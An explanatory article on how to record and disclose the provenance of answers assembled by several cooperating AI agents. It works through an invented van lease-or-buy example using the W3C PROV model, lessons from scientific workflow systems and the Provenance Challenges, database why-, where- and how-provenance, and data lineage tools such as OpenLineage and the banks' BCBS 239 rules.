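# Recording and disclosing the provenance of answers assembled by many AI agents

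## What is the provenance of an answer that many AI agents produced?

Provenance is an account of where something came from and how it reached its present form. Museums record a painting's provenance as a list of past owners and sales, and scientists record the provenance of data as a list of the instruments and programs that produced each file. The same idea applies to text written by an AI product, but it is harder to apply when several programs contributed. Many AI products now split a question among several agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses steps, calls tools such as web search, and acts on the results. Another agent then merges the findings. The provenance of the finished text is a record of the agents, models, tools and sources used to produce it, and of how work passed between them.

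### From one question to one answer

A lead agent divides a task among subagents and merges their results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such a design in June 2025. In the passages that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the lead agent plans the research and then creates subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take in at one time), explores one aspect of the question and condenses its findings for the lead agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, a separate agent adds the citations after the report is written. On the company's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed the same model working alone by 90.2%.

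Other companies sell similar arrangements. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting some ChatGPT Pro subscribers send one request to several agents at once, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users*. Coding products also delegate work to subagents, with smaller gains. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) found that parallel subagents raised pass rates on hidden tests by only about 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly drawn tasks, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent.

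Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have difficulty when they must deal with one another as peers. Treating agents as tools also makes record-keeping easier, because each hand-off is a message that software can store.

The running example is an invented case in which a user asks whether to lease or buy a delivery van for five years. The lead agent, a planner, writes two briefs. Searcher A looks into leasing and returns a cost of 420 euros a month, or 25,200 euros in all. Searcher B looks into buying and returns a price of 38,000 euros and a resale value of 14,000, for a net cost of 24,000. The planner passes the two totals to a calculator, which returns a difference of 1,200. A writing agent then reports that buying saves 1,200 euros.

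The advice is wrong only because Searcher B took the resale value from an outdated page. The true value is 11,000 euros, so buying costs 27,000 euros and leasing is 1,800 euros cheaper. A's figure was right, the calculator subtracted correctly, and the writer reported what it received.

Nothing in the final sentence shows where the fault arose. The planner dropped the figure of 14,000 when it passed on totals, and the writer never had the page in its context window. This loss of detail is part of the design. Anthropic's article, as Willison quotes it, says, "The essence of search is compression." Revision removes more detail. *The Chronicles of Foundation AI for Forensics of Multi-Agent Provenance* (Chang and Echizen, 2025) notes that a later agent may overwrite earlier work to keep the text consistent, leaving no discernible trace of who contributed what. Some traces of how the work was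 produced do sometimes survive. Zhang found that teams of agents wrote code with more files and shorter functions than single agents did, but this pattern hardly identifies the author of any one function.

A citation would help the user, who could at least open the resale page. But if a system adds citations after writing the answer, an agent matches each citation's source to a finished sentence, and that source may not be the one the searcher relied on.

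### Trace, provenance and lineage

The words "trace" and "provenance" overlap in everyday use. A trace is the stored material of a run: prompts, messages, tool calls, tool results and outputs. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on the subject, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve "provenance" for a structure that also records how those items are related. The trace of the van run contains B's search query, the text of the resale page and B's finding, each with a time. The provenance also records that B's finding came from that page.

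Time order cannot substitute for such a relation. A and B worked in parallel, so A may well have returned the lease price a second before B returned the purchase cost, without B using it. Wang and colleagues therefore record time as a property of each item and do not treat "came after" as a link.

Data engineers call the same practice data lineage, and the items they track are tables, columns and the jobs that compute one from another. They follow lineage backwards from a wrong number to its inputs, or forwards from a bad input to everything it affected. In the van example, one could trace the user's 1,200 back to the outdated page, then find every other customer whose answer drew on that page.

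### The example as a PROV graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such records, *PROV-DM* (2013), which has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as an idea, a file or a web page, with some fixed aspects. An activity takes place over time and uses entities or produces new ones. An agent is anything that "bears some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

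That last sense is wider than the one in AI because it includes people, organisations and any running software. The calculator in the van example can therefore be an agent in PROV, though in AI terms it is a tool because no language model in it chooses steps.

| Activity | Responsible agent (PROV sense) | Entities used | Entities generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planner | User's question | Brief for A, brief for B |
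| Lease search | Searcher A | Brief for A, lease page | Lease finding: 25,200 |
| Purchase search | Searcher B | Brief for B, price page, resale page | Purchase finding: 38,000 − 14,000 = 24,000 |
| Comparison | Calculator | Totals from both findings | Difference: 1,200 |
| Writing | Writer | User's question, difference | Final answer |

Each row yields PROV statements. For example, the purchase search *used* the resale page, and the purchase finding *wasGeneratedBy* the purchase search. Two other relations omit the activities. The purchase finding *wasDerivedFrom* the resale page, and the final answer *wasAttributedTo* the writer. By convention, the arrows point from later things to earlier ones, so a reader can trace the answer back through the difference and the purchase finding to the resale page.

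W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes a similar search. Betty, a blogger, suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She retrieves the article's provenance and traces the chart to data aggregated by region, and then to a government dataset. She also learns that a man named Derek compiled the chart on behalf of a company.

Derivation needs more care than the other relations. Suppose searcher B also opened a page of customer reviews and took nothing from it. B's search used that page and generated the finding, but the finding does not derive from the reviews. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. Use followed by generation is necessary but not sufficient for derivation, and the standard does not specify how to establish that one thing actually derived from another.

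Attribution can mislead in a different way, because it attributes the answer to the writer, which made no mistake. PROV's delegation relation, *actedOnBehalfOf*, can show that searcher B worked for the planner and the planner for the company that runs the product. Under W3C's definition, whoever delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome, but PROV has no measure of how much.

Web pages also change. W3C treats a page and each of its versions as separate entities, so a record can point to the version someone read. If the publisher of the resale page corrects the figure from 14,000 to 11,000 next month, a record with only the address will lead the user to the corrected page, with no sign of where 14,000 came from.

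### What happened, and what justifies the answer

The PROV graph records what happened, but it has no relation for expressing that a page justifies a claim. Wang and colleagues therefore separate two views of a run. The process view is the full graph of steps, materials and influences. The support view keeps only the claims, the evidence for or against them, and the links showing that one text came from another. They define evidence as supporting a claim when taking the evidence as given raises the warrant for the claim above a threshold fixed in advance. A third party can judge support by reading the evidence and the claim, without knowing whether any agent opened the source.

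In the van example, the support view is short. The lease page supports "leasing costs 25,200", and the price and resale pages together support "buying costs 24,000 net". Those two claims support "buying saves 1,200". Every link holds, even the one from the outdated resale page, which does support the figure of 14,000 if accepted. The reasoning is valid but a premise is false, and only evidence from outside the run, such as a current price guide showing 11,000, can reveal that. The support view provides a short list of premises to check.

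Neither view is enough to rebuild the other. In a second run, one agent could open the same pages and do the subtraction itself. The claims and evidence would be the same, and so would the support view, so a developer with only that view could not tell whether a searcher B had been involved.

If the original run differed only in one line of the resale page, so that 14,000 was the value of a van after three years, B would still open the same page and return the same figure. Every *used* and *wasGeneratedBy* link would stay the same, but the page would no longer support a claim about five years. A person could notice this from a trace that includes the page's text. Software can log which page B opened as it happens, but a person still has to read the text and judge whether it supports the claim.

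Wang and colleagues most want to keep visible the cases where something influenced an answer without supporting it. Suppose the current price guide failed to load, so B used the old page. The error message caused the mistake but doesn't support the answer, so it belongs only in the process view. A company that kept only the support view would fix the resale figure without learning that the price guide had failed to load.

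The process view can at least suggest where to look. Wang and colleagues add a "candidate" link from a source to a claim when content could have flowed between them through the recorded steps and nobody has yet judged whether the source supports the claim. One such link would run from the resale page to the final answer, and it would mean only that the page may have contributed.

### Training data and AI labels are separate matters

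In discussions of AI, provenance can also mean a record of a model's training data, covering where the texts came from and under what terms. This record is the same for every answer the model gives, so it would not lead anyone to the resale page. However, a model may produce a figure from what it learned in training even when a relevant document is in its context window. Wang and colleagues rule that such a claim does not derive from the document. If B had produced 14,000 this way, an accurate record would show a model call and no source.

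Labels and watermarks mark a text as AI-made, so the wrong answer about the van and a corrected one would carry the same label. A common kind of text watermark makes a model favour certain words, in a pattern that a statistical test can later detect. Chang and Echizen note that such a watermark usually ties a text to a single source, that several watermarks in one text may overwrite one another, and that their order may be impossible to recover.

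They propose a richer mark, which uses the choice of words to encode the sequence of agents that worked on a text. Their tests used two to four copies of a small Llama model, each continuing the previous one's text, over three to six turns. The decoder compares the text with every possible sequence, and with four agents and six turns there are already 5⁶, or 15,625, of them. Because the mark is in the text itself, it has an advantage over a separate record, which can be lost when someone copies the text elsewhere. But the mark encodes only which agents wrote and in what order, so it would not record the outdated page.

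### Who wants the record, and for what

The user wants to decide whether to rely on the answer, and a small part of the support view is the better starting point for that. The answer depends on three figures, and a buyer who knows something about vans might well doubt one of them, the resale value, on sight.

Developers need the process view to find and repair the step that failed. The planner may have written a poor brief, the search tool may have ranked an old page first, or B may have ignored a date. Once they know, they can trace forwards from the page to other answers that used it and correct those too. Wang and colleagues list this kind of recovery as one of the purposes of provenance, along with verification, attribution, debugging, safety enforcement and audit.

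Some answers affect people who didn't ask for them. Suppose a bank asks a system of this kind about a courier firm and then refuses the firm a loan for a van. The firm would want to know which facts about it went into the answer and where they came from, so that it could contest any that were wrong.

Auditors care more about whether a company follows its rules across thousands of runs, such as a rule against using prices more than six months old, than about one van. W3C gives an example from its own publishing process. Every working draft needs a prior publication request, and a provenance record would let an auditor check that the request existed. The standard also allows a record to be an entity with its own provenance, so the auditor can ask who compiled it and when.

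The user who followed the advice is 1,800 euros worse off, and a court would use the record to decide who is responsible. B's figure was decisive, because replacing 14,000 with 11,000 reverses the recommendation. It is harder to determine whether a better brief from the planner would have led B to the right page. As Wang and colleagues observe, a log can show that a subagent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have differed without it.

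## What did scientific workflow systems learn about recording provenance?

Scientists faced the same record-keeping problem earlier, with ordinary programs instead of agents. A scientific workflow system runs a computation with many steps, such as downloading gene sequences, aligning them and building an evolutionary tree. The scientist describes the steps and how they connect, often in a diagram. A program called the workflow engine then runs them, calling each tool or web service and passing one step's output to the next. A lead agent does similar work but also chooses the steps.

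### Recording by the engine

The workflow engine handles every call, so developers can add recording in one place and scientists don't have to write anything down. *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015) gives this as one reason why workflow research shaped the study of provenance so much. Another reason is that scientists build their own workflows, so they already understand the steps when they read a record of them. A person who asks an AI product about a van doesn't already know the steps behind the answer.

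In the Kepler workflow system, one team added a program that passively recorded events from the workflow engine. According to the team's entry for the Provenance Challenge, a series of comparison exercises that began in 2006, the program recorded each start, stop and error, and each piece of data that one step sent to another. It also saved the data files. Kepler allowed steps to report information available only inside them, but the team did not use this option.

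Researchers in Manchester developed Taverna for bioinformatics. According to its Provenance Challenge entry, users could ask for the history of particular inputs or outputs and limit the answer to particular steps. VisTrails also recorded how users edited a workflow over time. If a scientist changed a setting and the resulting image looked different, the record included the edit that helped explain the difference.

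A workflow engine usually captures only the inputs and outputs of each step. Missier (2016), in *The lifecycle of provenance metadata and its associated challenges and opportunities*, contrasts this coarse record with one that logs every time a program reads or writes a file. He adds that work involving people is harder to capture, because software can record only what they do through its interface. Similarly, the software that connects agents can record the brief searcher B received, the pages B opened and the finding B returned, but not which page the model relied on for a figure.

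### The recipe and the run

Workflow researchers distinguish prospective provenance, which describes the planned steps and how they connect, from retrospective provenance, which describes what happened in a particular run.

The same recipe can produce different runs. *Zoom\*UserViews* (Biton, Cohen-Boulakia and Davidson, 2007) describes a workflow that infers what a protein does from its evolutionary relatives. In one run, the engine checked the annotations on the sequences and performed the alignment step twice. In another, it could skip the check and perform the alignment six times. To tell that a run skipped the check, a reader needs both the recipe, which includes the check, and the retrospective record, which shows which steps ran and how many times.

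A PROV record can point to a plan, the recipe for a process, but it has no terms for the plan's tasks or the channels between them. PROV's designers left these terms out to keep the standard general. Missier describes an extension, ProvONE, that adds them for scientific workflows. DataONE, a large archive of environmental data, used ProvONE to let scientists search by provenance.

Agents that plan as they go have no prospective provenance of this kind. Before the van question arrived, the company had prompts, tools and code for starting subagents, but no diagram with a lease search and a purchase search in it. The planner created those steps during the run when it wrote the two briefs, which are the closest thing to a recipe. Software should therefore store the briefs, the time at which the planner wrote them and any later changes of plan.

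Missing steps are also harder to notice when the workflow isn't fixed in advance. If a fixed workflow included a step for checking the date of each price, an auditor could see that a run had skipped it. No one had specified such a step for the van run, so the record doesn't show that it is missing. The company could still write a rule that every price needs a date check and test each finished run against it.

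### The Provenance Challenges

By 2006, research groups had built many systems for recording provenance, but nobody knew how they compared. After a workshop in Chicago that May, researchers set a common exercise and invited others to try it. Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues write in *The First Provenance Challenge* that they intended the exercise to inform participants, not to rank them.

Every team worked from the same 15-step workflow, which aligns four brain scans with a reference scan, averages them, and makes a picture along each of three axes. Teams could run the real software or use dummy steps that produced the right files, since only the provenance recording mattered. They then tried to answer nine queries, which included finding everything that led to a particular picture, finding every alignment that used a certain setting and ran on a Monday, and identifying what had changed between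 two runs with different final steps.

Sixteen teams took part, and most could handle all nine queries. However, some queries were ambiguous, and the organisers could not tell whether the teams' answers were equivalent. The query about differences, for example, let each team decide how much detail to report. The teams also disagreed about what counts as provenance, such as whether it includes a user's notes on a file.

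The second challenge, which ended in June 2007, assumed that different systems had run different parts of the workflow. Each team had to combine other teams' records with its own and query the result. Some systems described steps and others described dependencies between data. According to the Provenance Challenge workshop summary, this difference caused little of the expected trouble because both kinds of system recorded inputs and outputs, so teams converted between them easily.

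Names caused more trouble because, when one system's output became another's input, the two records used different identifiers for the same file. In the *Second Provenance Challenge*, the VisTrails team had to match them by hand. Participants also discussed comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents and are the same for identical files.

That workshop led to a shared data model, the Open Provenance Model (OPM). In 2009, fourteen teams tested it on a workflow that loads observations from the Pan-STARRS sky survey into a database. *The third provenance challenge on using the open provenance model for interoperability* (2011) describes how they recorded the run, queried it and exchanged the records as OPM documents. According to the Provenance Challenge website, a fourth challenge started in 2010, but the organisers ended it early after W3C had set up a working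 group. That group later produced PROV.

### Why a common vocabulary was not enough

In their history of PROV, Moreau and colleagues conclude that the third challenge showed that systems could exchange provenance. In *Towards Query Interoperability*, Braun, Seltzer and colleagues found this harder when they tried it on their own workflows. They wanted to load records from PASS, a modified Linux kernel from Harvard that observes what programs do, into PLUS, a system from the research organisation MITRE that mostly relies on applications to report their activity. Both systems could import and export OPM.

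Naming was a problem again, because PASS might identify a file as object 42, version 7, while PLUS identified the same file as 123456789. When an object changed, PASS gave it a new version, whereas PLUS treated every object as fixed and created a new one. Even a tiny test program, which wrote a line of text to one file and copied it to another, produced 25 objects in PASS, or 114 counting each version separately.

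OPM also had no agreed way to record the order of a program's options. Some programs accept both "ignore case" and "case sensitive" and obey whichever comes last, so a valid record could list both options without showing which one the program obeyed. Braun and colleagues also point out that systems track provenance in different units. If one system tracks each line of a file and another tracks the whole file, someone must define how the lines correspond to the file.

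They proposed dictionaries that translate names between systems, groupings that relate fine-grained items to coarse ones, and stricter rules for exported records, such as requiring a type for every item.

PROV came later, but two companies could both produce valid PROV and still be unable to join their records. Suppose the company behind the van product rents searcher B from another firm. The planner's log identifies B's finding as "result 17", while B's own log uses a different number. The planner's log also records the purchase search as one activity, where B's log records five. A developer could trace the figure of 24,000 back only as far as "result 17". The two firms need to agree on identifiers before the run, or at least exchange checksums of the text that passes between them.

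### Workflows that stopped working

A good record of how a result was produced should help someone reproduce it, but even a complete recipe often failed to do so. In *Why workflows break*, Zhao, Gomez-perez and colleagues (2012) studied Taverna workflows from myExperiment, a public site where scientists share workflows. They call a workflow's loss of the ability to run again or to give the same results "decay".

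*Using a suite of ontologies for preserving workflow-centric research objects* (Belhajjame, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) reports that nearly 80% of the 92 workflows in an earlier study had decayed, meaning that a person who downloaded them could not understand or run them. Changes in outside resources caused half of the decay. For instance, many workflows stopped working when the biological database KEGG replaced one type of web service with another. Some 15% of the 92 could no longer run because they came without example data, and a written description of the inputs was rarely enough to replace it. The remaining causes were poor documentation and missing local software.

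The sample is small and comes from one site, so the 80% is not a general failure rate. But Zhao and colleagues expected their findings to apply to other systems that depend heavily on outside resources, as agents that search the web do.

Agents also fail in a less obvious way. A workflow whose web service has disappeared usually stops with an error, so the scientist knows something is wrong. When the price guide fails to load in the van example, searcher B still returns a plausible figure, and the system keeps running but gives a worse answer.

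Belhajjame and colleagues argue that records of earlier runs would help with all four causes. These records contain real inputs that can serve as examples, details of the original software, and intermediate results that would let a scientist resume after a broken step. A year later, Missier judged that provenance had largely yet to deliver on its promise of making science reproducible. But he and his colleagues had the more modest success of being able to explain why an original run and an attempted reproduction gave different results, by comparing the records of the two.

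### Showing only the relevant steps

Automatic recording produces far more provenance than most people want to read. *On user views in scientific workflow systems* (Davidson, Chen and colleagues) cites an estimate that provenance can amount to a tenfold increase over the original input data. Biton and colleagues built ZOOM, a system that lets each scientist mark the steps that matter and then groups the other steps around them. They call the result a user view.

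In the example, two scientists, Joe and Mary, use the same protein workflow. Several steps only reformat data, and neither wants to see them. Only Mary cares about a step that corrects the alignment. In one run, the alignment took place twice, with a correction in between. If they ask where the final tree came from, both get accurate answers, but Mary's shows two rounds of alignment and the data that passed through the correction, while Joe's shows a single alignment step.

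*Optimizing User Views for Workflows*, by Biton, Davidson and colleagues, allows at most one relevant step in each group of a view, so that the group can take its meaning from that step. A good view must also keep every path between relevant steps without creating new ones. Within those limits, it should hide as much as possible.

In the van example, suppose the buyer marks as relevant the two steps in which searchers A and B write their findings. The run has 11 steps, including the failed price guide, and the rules reduce them to four groups.

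| Group | Steps inside | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Write the briefs | User's question | Two briefs |
| Lease search | Search; open lease page; write finding | Brief for A, lease page | 25,200 |
| Purchase search | Search; try price guide; open price page; open resale page; write finding | Brief for B, price page, resale page | 24,000 |
| Comparison and writing | Subtract; write answer | User's question, both totals | Final answer |

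Putting the planner in the same group as searcher A would make the diagram misleading. The planner also sent a brief to B, so the diagram would have an arrow from the lease group to the purchase search, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the purchase figure depended on the lease figure. The planner cannot join the calculator and the writer either, because results from one search would then appear to flow back into the other.

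The buyer's view still includes the resale page, the item most worth checking. It omits the price guide's error message because that message passed only between steps inside the purchase search. A developer who wants to know why B used an old page would therefore need to mark the attempt to open the price guide as relevant, which produces a different view of the same record. Grouping steps can also keep them private.

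ZOOM builds its views from the recipe, before any run. With agents, software would have to build the view from the finished run, and the buyer could not say in advance which steps matter. A company could instead mark certain types of step, such as writing a finding, as relevant by default.

### Packaging the record with the materials

Researchers responded to workflow decay by packaging the workflow, its data and the record of a run together. The same file may be used in many experiments, as Belhajjame and colleagues note, so a package also has to describe the role each file played in the experiment it records. Otherwise the link between a result and a particular version of its inputs can be lost when the files move to another laboratory.

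RO-Crate ("RO" stands for "research object") is a current format for such packages. It combines the files with a description that software can read. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) outlines a plan for a version that covers workflow runs. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues present that version, called Workflow Run RO-Crate, in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (2023).

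The 2021 plan simplified an earlier format, CWLProv. At the top level, the package would describe only the whole workflow's inputs and outputs, which almost any engine could report with minor changes. Developers who had a detailed PROV record of the steps could include it as a separate file. Systems that record very different amounts of detail can therefore use the same format, but readers cannot compare individual steps between two packages that share only the top level.

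A package for the van answer could follow the same pattern. The top level would hold the question, the answer, and the text of the lease, price and resale pages as the searchers read them. A second file would hold the steps, including the briefs, the failed request and the name and version of each model.

### What carries over to agents

A company that runs agents can copy workflow engines by recording messages and tool calls automatically, so it does not need to ask a model to recall which pages it opened. This is harder when the agents belong to several firms, because no central system observes them all. Missier notes that someone must then reconstruct the history from fragments, which may be incomplete or contradict one another.

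A small core vocabulary has also worked well. The teams in the second challenge could read one another's records because every record described steps, inputs and outputs. Specialists later added terms for workflows in ProvONE, and then for AI agents in PROV-AGENT.

The first challenge also gives a reason to choose the queries before designing the record. Holland, Seltzer and colleagues (2007) acknowledge in *PASSing the provenance challenge* that the Harvard group behind PASS had concentrated on collecting and storing provenance before it took part. Queries impose requirements that a designer could easily overlook. Answering "Which customers received an answer based on this resale page?" requires a page identifier that stays the same across runs. Answering "Did B try a better source first?" requires the software to keep failed requests, which a developer might otherwise delete as clutter.

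Inputs need to be in the archive too. In the Provenance Challenge's *New Provenance Queries*, one participant imagined a scientist returning to the brain-scan workflow five years later, after the software and file formats had changed. For an agent, the inputs include the text of the web pages it read.

Other lessons depend on being able to run a step again. A workflow step that subtracts two numbers or averages four images will normally give the same output for the same input, so workflow designers can delete some intermediate results and recompute them when needed, a trade-off that Missier discusses. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a hosted model may give different answers even when a developer turns that randomness down. If searcher B's finding is missing from the record, a second run will produce a new finding and cannot recover the old one, so the system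 has to store model outputs when they first appear.

Because of the same randomness, if B finds a resale value of 11,000 on the second attempt, this does not show that the first record was false. Instead of repeating the search once, a developer who has the original brief and pages could learn more by running it 50 times and counting how often B chooses the outdated page.

Even that is possible only while the model is available. When KEGG changed its web services, a scientist could at least try to rewrite the workflow for the new ones, because the database still existed. When a company withdraws a hosted model and keeps its weights private, outsiders have nothing to run, and a newer model given the same brief may search differently. After that, investigators can examine what B did only through the record the company made at the time.

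## What did databases and data lineage tools learn?

A workflow engine records what enters and leaves each step, but not what happens inside it. Database researchers could look inside a query because it combines rows from tables using a handful of exactly defined operations. Software can therefore calculate which input rows produced each row of the result.

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) observed in *Data Provenance* that people usually lose track of where data came from when they copy, transcribe or transform databases. They called this an acute problem in some scientific databases.

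### Why-provenance and where-provenance

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains the main ideas with an invented travel website. One table lists travel agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency with a boat tour. HarborCruz appears in the result because of two rows, its entry in the agency table and its only boat tour. BayTours has two boat tours, and either one would have been enough, with its agency entry, to include it in the result.

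An early definition of provenance includes every row that contributed to a result. For BayTours, it lists the agency's entry and both tours but doesn't show that one tour would have been enough. A list of sources at the end of an AI answer likewise doesn't show which sources the answer didn't need.

Why-provenance, which Cheney and colleagues credit to Buneman and colleagues, separately records sets of input rows that are each sufficient to put a given row in the result. These sets are called witnesses. The BayTours row has two witnesses, each made up of the agency's entry and one of the tours.

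Where-provenance identifies the input table cell from which a query copied each value in its result. For example, the name "HarborCruz" came from the name column of the agency table. A value that the query computes, such as a sum, has no source cell.

In the van example, 14,000 has where-provenance because searcher B copied it from the resale page, but the net cost of 24,000 has none. Citing the resale page for the 24,000 would send the user to a page where that number doesn't appear.

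Two queries that always give the same result can still have different provenance. For example, the travel query could take the agency's name from the tours table instead, since the names in the two tables have to match. The result would be the same, but the where-provenance would point to a different table. Why-provenance can change too, but Cheney and colleagues note that the minimal witnesses, which contain no unnecessary rows, stay the same.

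### How-provenance and the cost of the van

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen developed how-provenance, which describes how input rows combine, in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). They label each input row and write the provenance of each output row as a formula. A multiplication sign means the query used rows together, and a plus sign means it could reach the same result in more than one way.

Suppose searcher B had found the van's price of 38,000 euros on two pages, p1 and p2, and the resale value of 14,000 only on page r. If B stored these figures in a database, a query could join each price to the resale value and subtract. It would reach 24,000 twice, once from p1 and r and once from p2 and r:

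p1 · r + p2 · r = (p1 + p2) · r

The + and · signs describe how the query used the pages, not how the prices were subtracted. Replacing an unreliable page's label with 0 and the others with 1 shows whether the figure is still supported without that page. The figure is still supported without p1, because (0 + 1) · 1 = 1, but not without r, because (1 + 1) · 0 = 0.

The same formula can answer other questions if the two signs take on other meanings. The checking times in the last row are invented.

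| Question | p1, p2, r | Meaning of + | Meaning of · | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the figure survive the loss of p1? | no, yes, yes | or | and | yes |
| Does it survive the loss of r? | yes, yes, no | or | and | no |
| In how many ways did the query reach it? | 1, 1, 1 | add | multiply | 2 |
| How many minutes does the quickest full check take? | 5, 20, 10 | take the smaller | add | 15 |

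This works for any pair of operations that form a commutative semiring, which means they obey a few familiar laws. For example, the order of the terms must not matter, and a · (b + c) must equal a · b + a · c. Green and colleagues proved that the standard rules for rearranging database queries hold for labelled tables exactly when the labels obey these laws. They also proved that software can compute the formula once, fill in the values later, and get the same result as running the query on those values from the start.

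The formulas record differences that a flat list of sources omits. In one example, two output rows depend on the same two input rows, a and b, and their formulas are 2a² + ab and 2b² + ab. The term 2a² means the query can produce the first output row in two ways that each use a twice and don't use b. Deleting b would therefore remove the second output row but not the first.

Green and colleagues wanted the algebra for a system in which research groups share data directly with one another. When one group deletes a record, the others need to know which of their own records to remove. Each group may also want to accept only data from sources it trusts.

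Calculating the probability that an answer is right requires knowing whether its sources are independent. Suppose p1 has a 90% chance of being right, p2 80% and r 60%. If the pages are independent, the chance that r and at least one price page are right is 0.98 × 0.6, or about 59%. But if p2 copied its price from p1, the second page adds nothing and the chance is 54%. The formula doesn't reveal such copying unless someone has recorded where the pages got their figures.

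The algebra also covers only queries that combine existing rows. In the original run, B used the old resale page because the current price guide failed to load. A rule such as "use this page if no current guide is available" depends on the guide's absence, and the formula has no symbol for absence.

### Why the algebra is not exact for generated text

For the queries it covers, applying the algebra takes no judgement, because the database itself performs every operation and reads every row. Anyone can test the formula by deleting a row and running the query again. A company can postpone the calculation until someone asks for it, as long as it keeps the query and the input tables.

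A language model has no operation that corresponds to joining the price page to the resale page. It computes each new word from all the text in its context window, using billions of numbers it learned in training. Any part of that text can affect the result to some degree. Even a complete record of this arithmetic would not show where to put a plus sign and where to put a multiplication sign.

Deleting a page doesn't produce a formula for the answer either. If p1 disappeared, B might take the price from p2, start another search or produce a price it learned in training. Repeating the run many times would only show how often the answer changes.

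One can still write (p1 + p2) · r for a claim in an AI answer, but the formula then expresses the judgement of someone who has read the pages and thinks either price page is enough support. If p2 gives the price without tax, that judgement is wrong, and so is every calculation based on it.

Software can record exact provenance for the parts of an agent's work that ordinary programs carry out, such as the calculator's subtraction or a database query. If the planner had passed the purchase price and the resale value to the calculator separately, the software could have recorded exactly how the difference depended on the figure of 14,000. B's reading of the page would then have been the uncertain part.

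### How lineage tools collect their records

Companies rarely track individual rows this way. Their data passes through many databases and programs, and engineers mostly want to know which tables feed which reports. OpenLineage is an open standard for collecting this information from different tools in one format.

The OpenLineage standard describes data processing in terms of jobs, runs and datasets. A job is a task that a company runs repeatedly, such as updating a table every night. A run is one execution of a job, and a dataset is a table or file that the job reads or writes. When a run starts, the tool executing it sends a message, called an event, with the job's name, a unique identifier for the run, the time and any known inputs and outputs. The tool sends another event when the run finishes or fails. Events can also include optional blocks, called facets, with details such as column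 names or the text of a query.

A server then joins the events into a graph. If one job writes a table and another reads it, both sets of events contain the table's name, so the server can connect them. This works only if every tool uses the same name for the table, which was the main difficulty in the Provenance Challenges. OpenLineage therefore has rules for building a dataset's name from its location, so that tools following them independently produce the same name.

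As in workflow systems, recording is automatic. A plug-in for the scheduler or processing engine sends the events, which saves effort and helps keep the record accurate. If someone changes a job and forgets to update the diagram in a manual, the diagram becomes wrong, but the next run of the changed job produces new events.

### Column-level lineage

A graph of tables is often too coarse. A table may have 200 columns, and a report may use one of them. Column-level lineage connects each output column to the input columns it depends on. Most databases use a language called SQL, so a tool can often work out these connections by reading the query. A leasing company might calculate the net cost of its vans like this:

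```sql
SELECT o.model, o.price - r.value AS net_cost
FROM offers o JOIN resale r ON o.model = r.model
WHERE r.age = 5
```

A parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts, first finds that `o` stands for the table `offers` and `r` for `resale`. It then analyzes the expression that computes each output column. The column `net_cost` depends on `offers.price` and `resale.value` because the query subtracts one from the other.

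The columns `model` and `age` also affect the net cost because they determine which rows the query uses, although neither contributes a number to it. If someone entered the wrong age for a van, the query could use a three-year resale value instead of a five-year one. OpenLineage can mark such a dependency as indirect, so that an engineer can include it or leave it out.

Column-level lineage is still much less detailed than how-provenance. It gives the same connections for every van in the table, so it doesn't show which resale value came from an outdated page. It also doesn't distinguish inputs that a job needs together from inputs that can replace one another. If a company kept p1 and p2 in separate tables, a lineage tool would warn that deleting the first table affects the net cost, even though the second would give the same figure.

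Parsing has practical limits. To interpret a query that asks for "all columns", a parser needs a list of the columns the table had when the query ran. Some programs assemble the query only when they run. When a query calls a function written in another language, the parser can identify what goes into the function but not what it does. And if a Python program reads a table, changes it in memory and writes a new one, there may be no SQL to parse.

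Spreadsheets cause a more serious gap. An analyst might download a table, correct some values by hand and upload the file under a new name. The lineage graph then shows no history for the new file and no further use of the original table. Systems that send no events leave similar gaps, which are common where data passes between departments or companies that use different tools. Renting searcher B from another firm would create one too. A missing connection in the graph may mean either that no data moved or that nobody recorded the movement.

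### What makes lineage worth paying for

Engineers often trace lineage forwards before they change a piece of data. They call this impact analysis. Someone who wants to rename a column, for example, can look up which reports might break. This resembles setting a label to 0 in the algebra and seeing which results disappear, except that the lineage graph gives a list of things to check rather than an exact answer.

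Impact analysis is probably the easiest way to justify the cost of recording lineage, because the engineer who makes a change benefits the same day, while an audit may come years later and mainly help someone else. Deloitte's *The new frontiers of data lineage in banking* reports that the large lineage programmes many banks began in response to supervisors are costly and hard to maintain, and often bring little business value. Deloitte is a consultancy with an interest in selling a better approach, but bank supervisors also write, in the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), that showing benefits such as lower costs can help secure investment in automated lineage tools.

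Agent developers likewise have reason to keep a provenance record even if users never ask to see it, because they need to find and correct every answer that used an outdated page.

### The banks' experience with BCBS 239

Banking is a long-running test of what happens when authorities demand traceable data. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that banks' computer systems could not support the broad management of financial risks. In January 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published 14 principles as BCBS 239. Eleven apply to systemically important banks, which had three years to comply, and three apply to supervisors, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

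The Basel Committee's *Risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2019) describes principles for how banks combine and report data about their risks. A bank should combine this data largely automatically, use consistent names or identifiers for customers and accounts, and maintain a dictionary of terms. It should also have controls on spreadsheets, document all its processes for combining data, and explain any manual workarounds.

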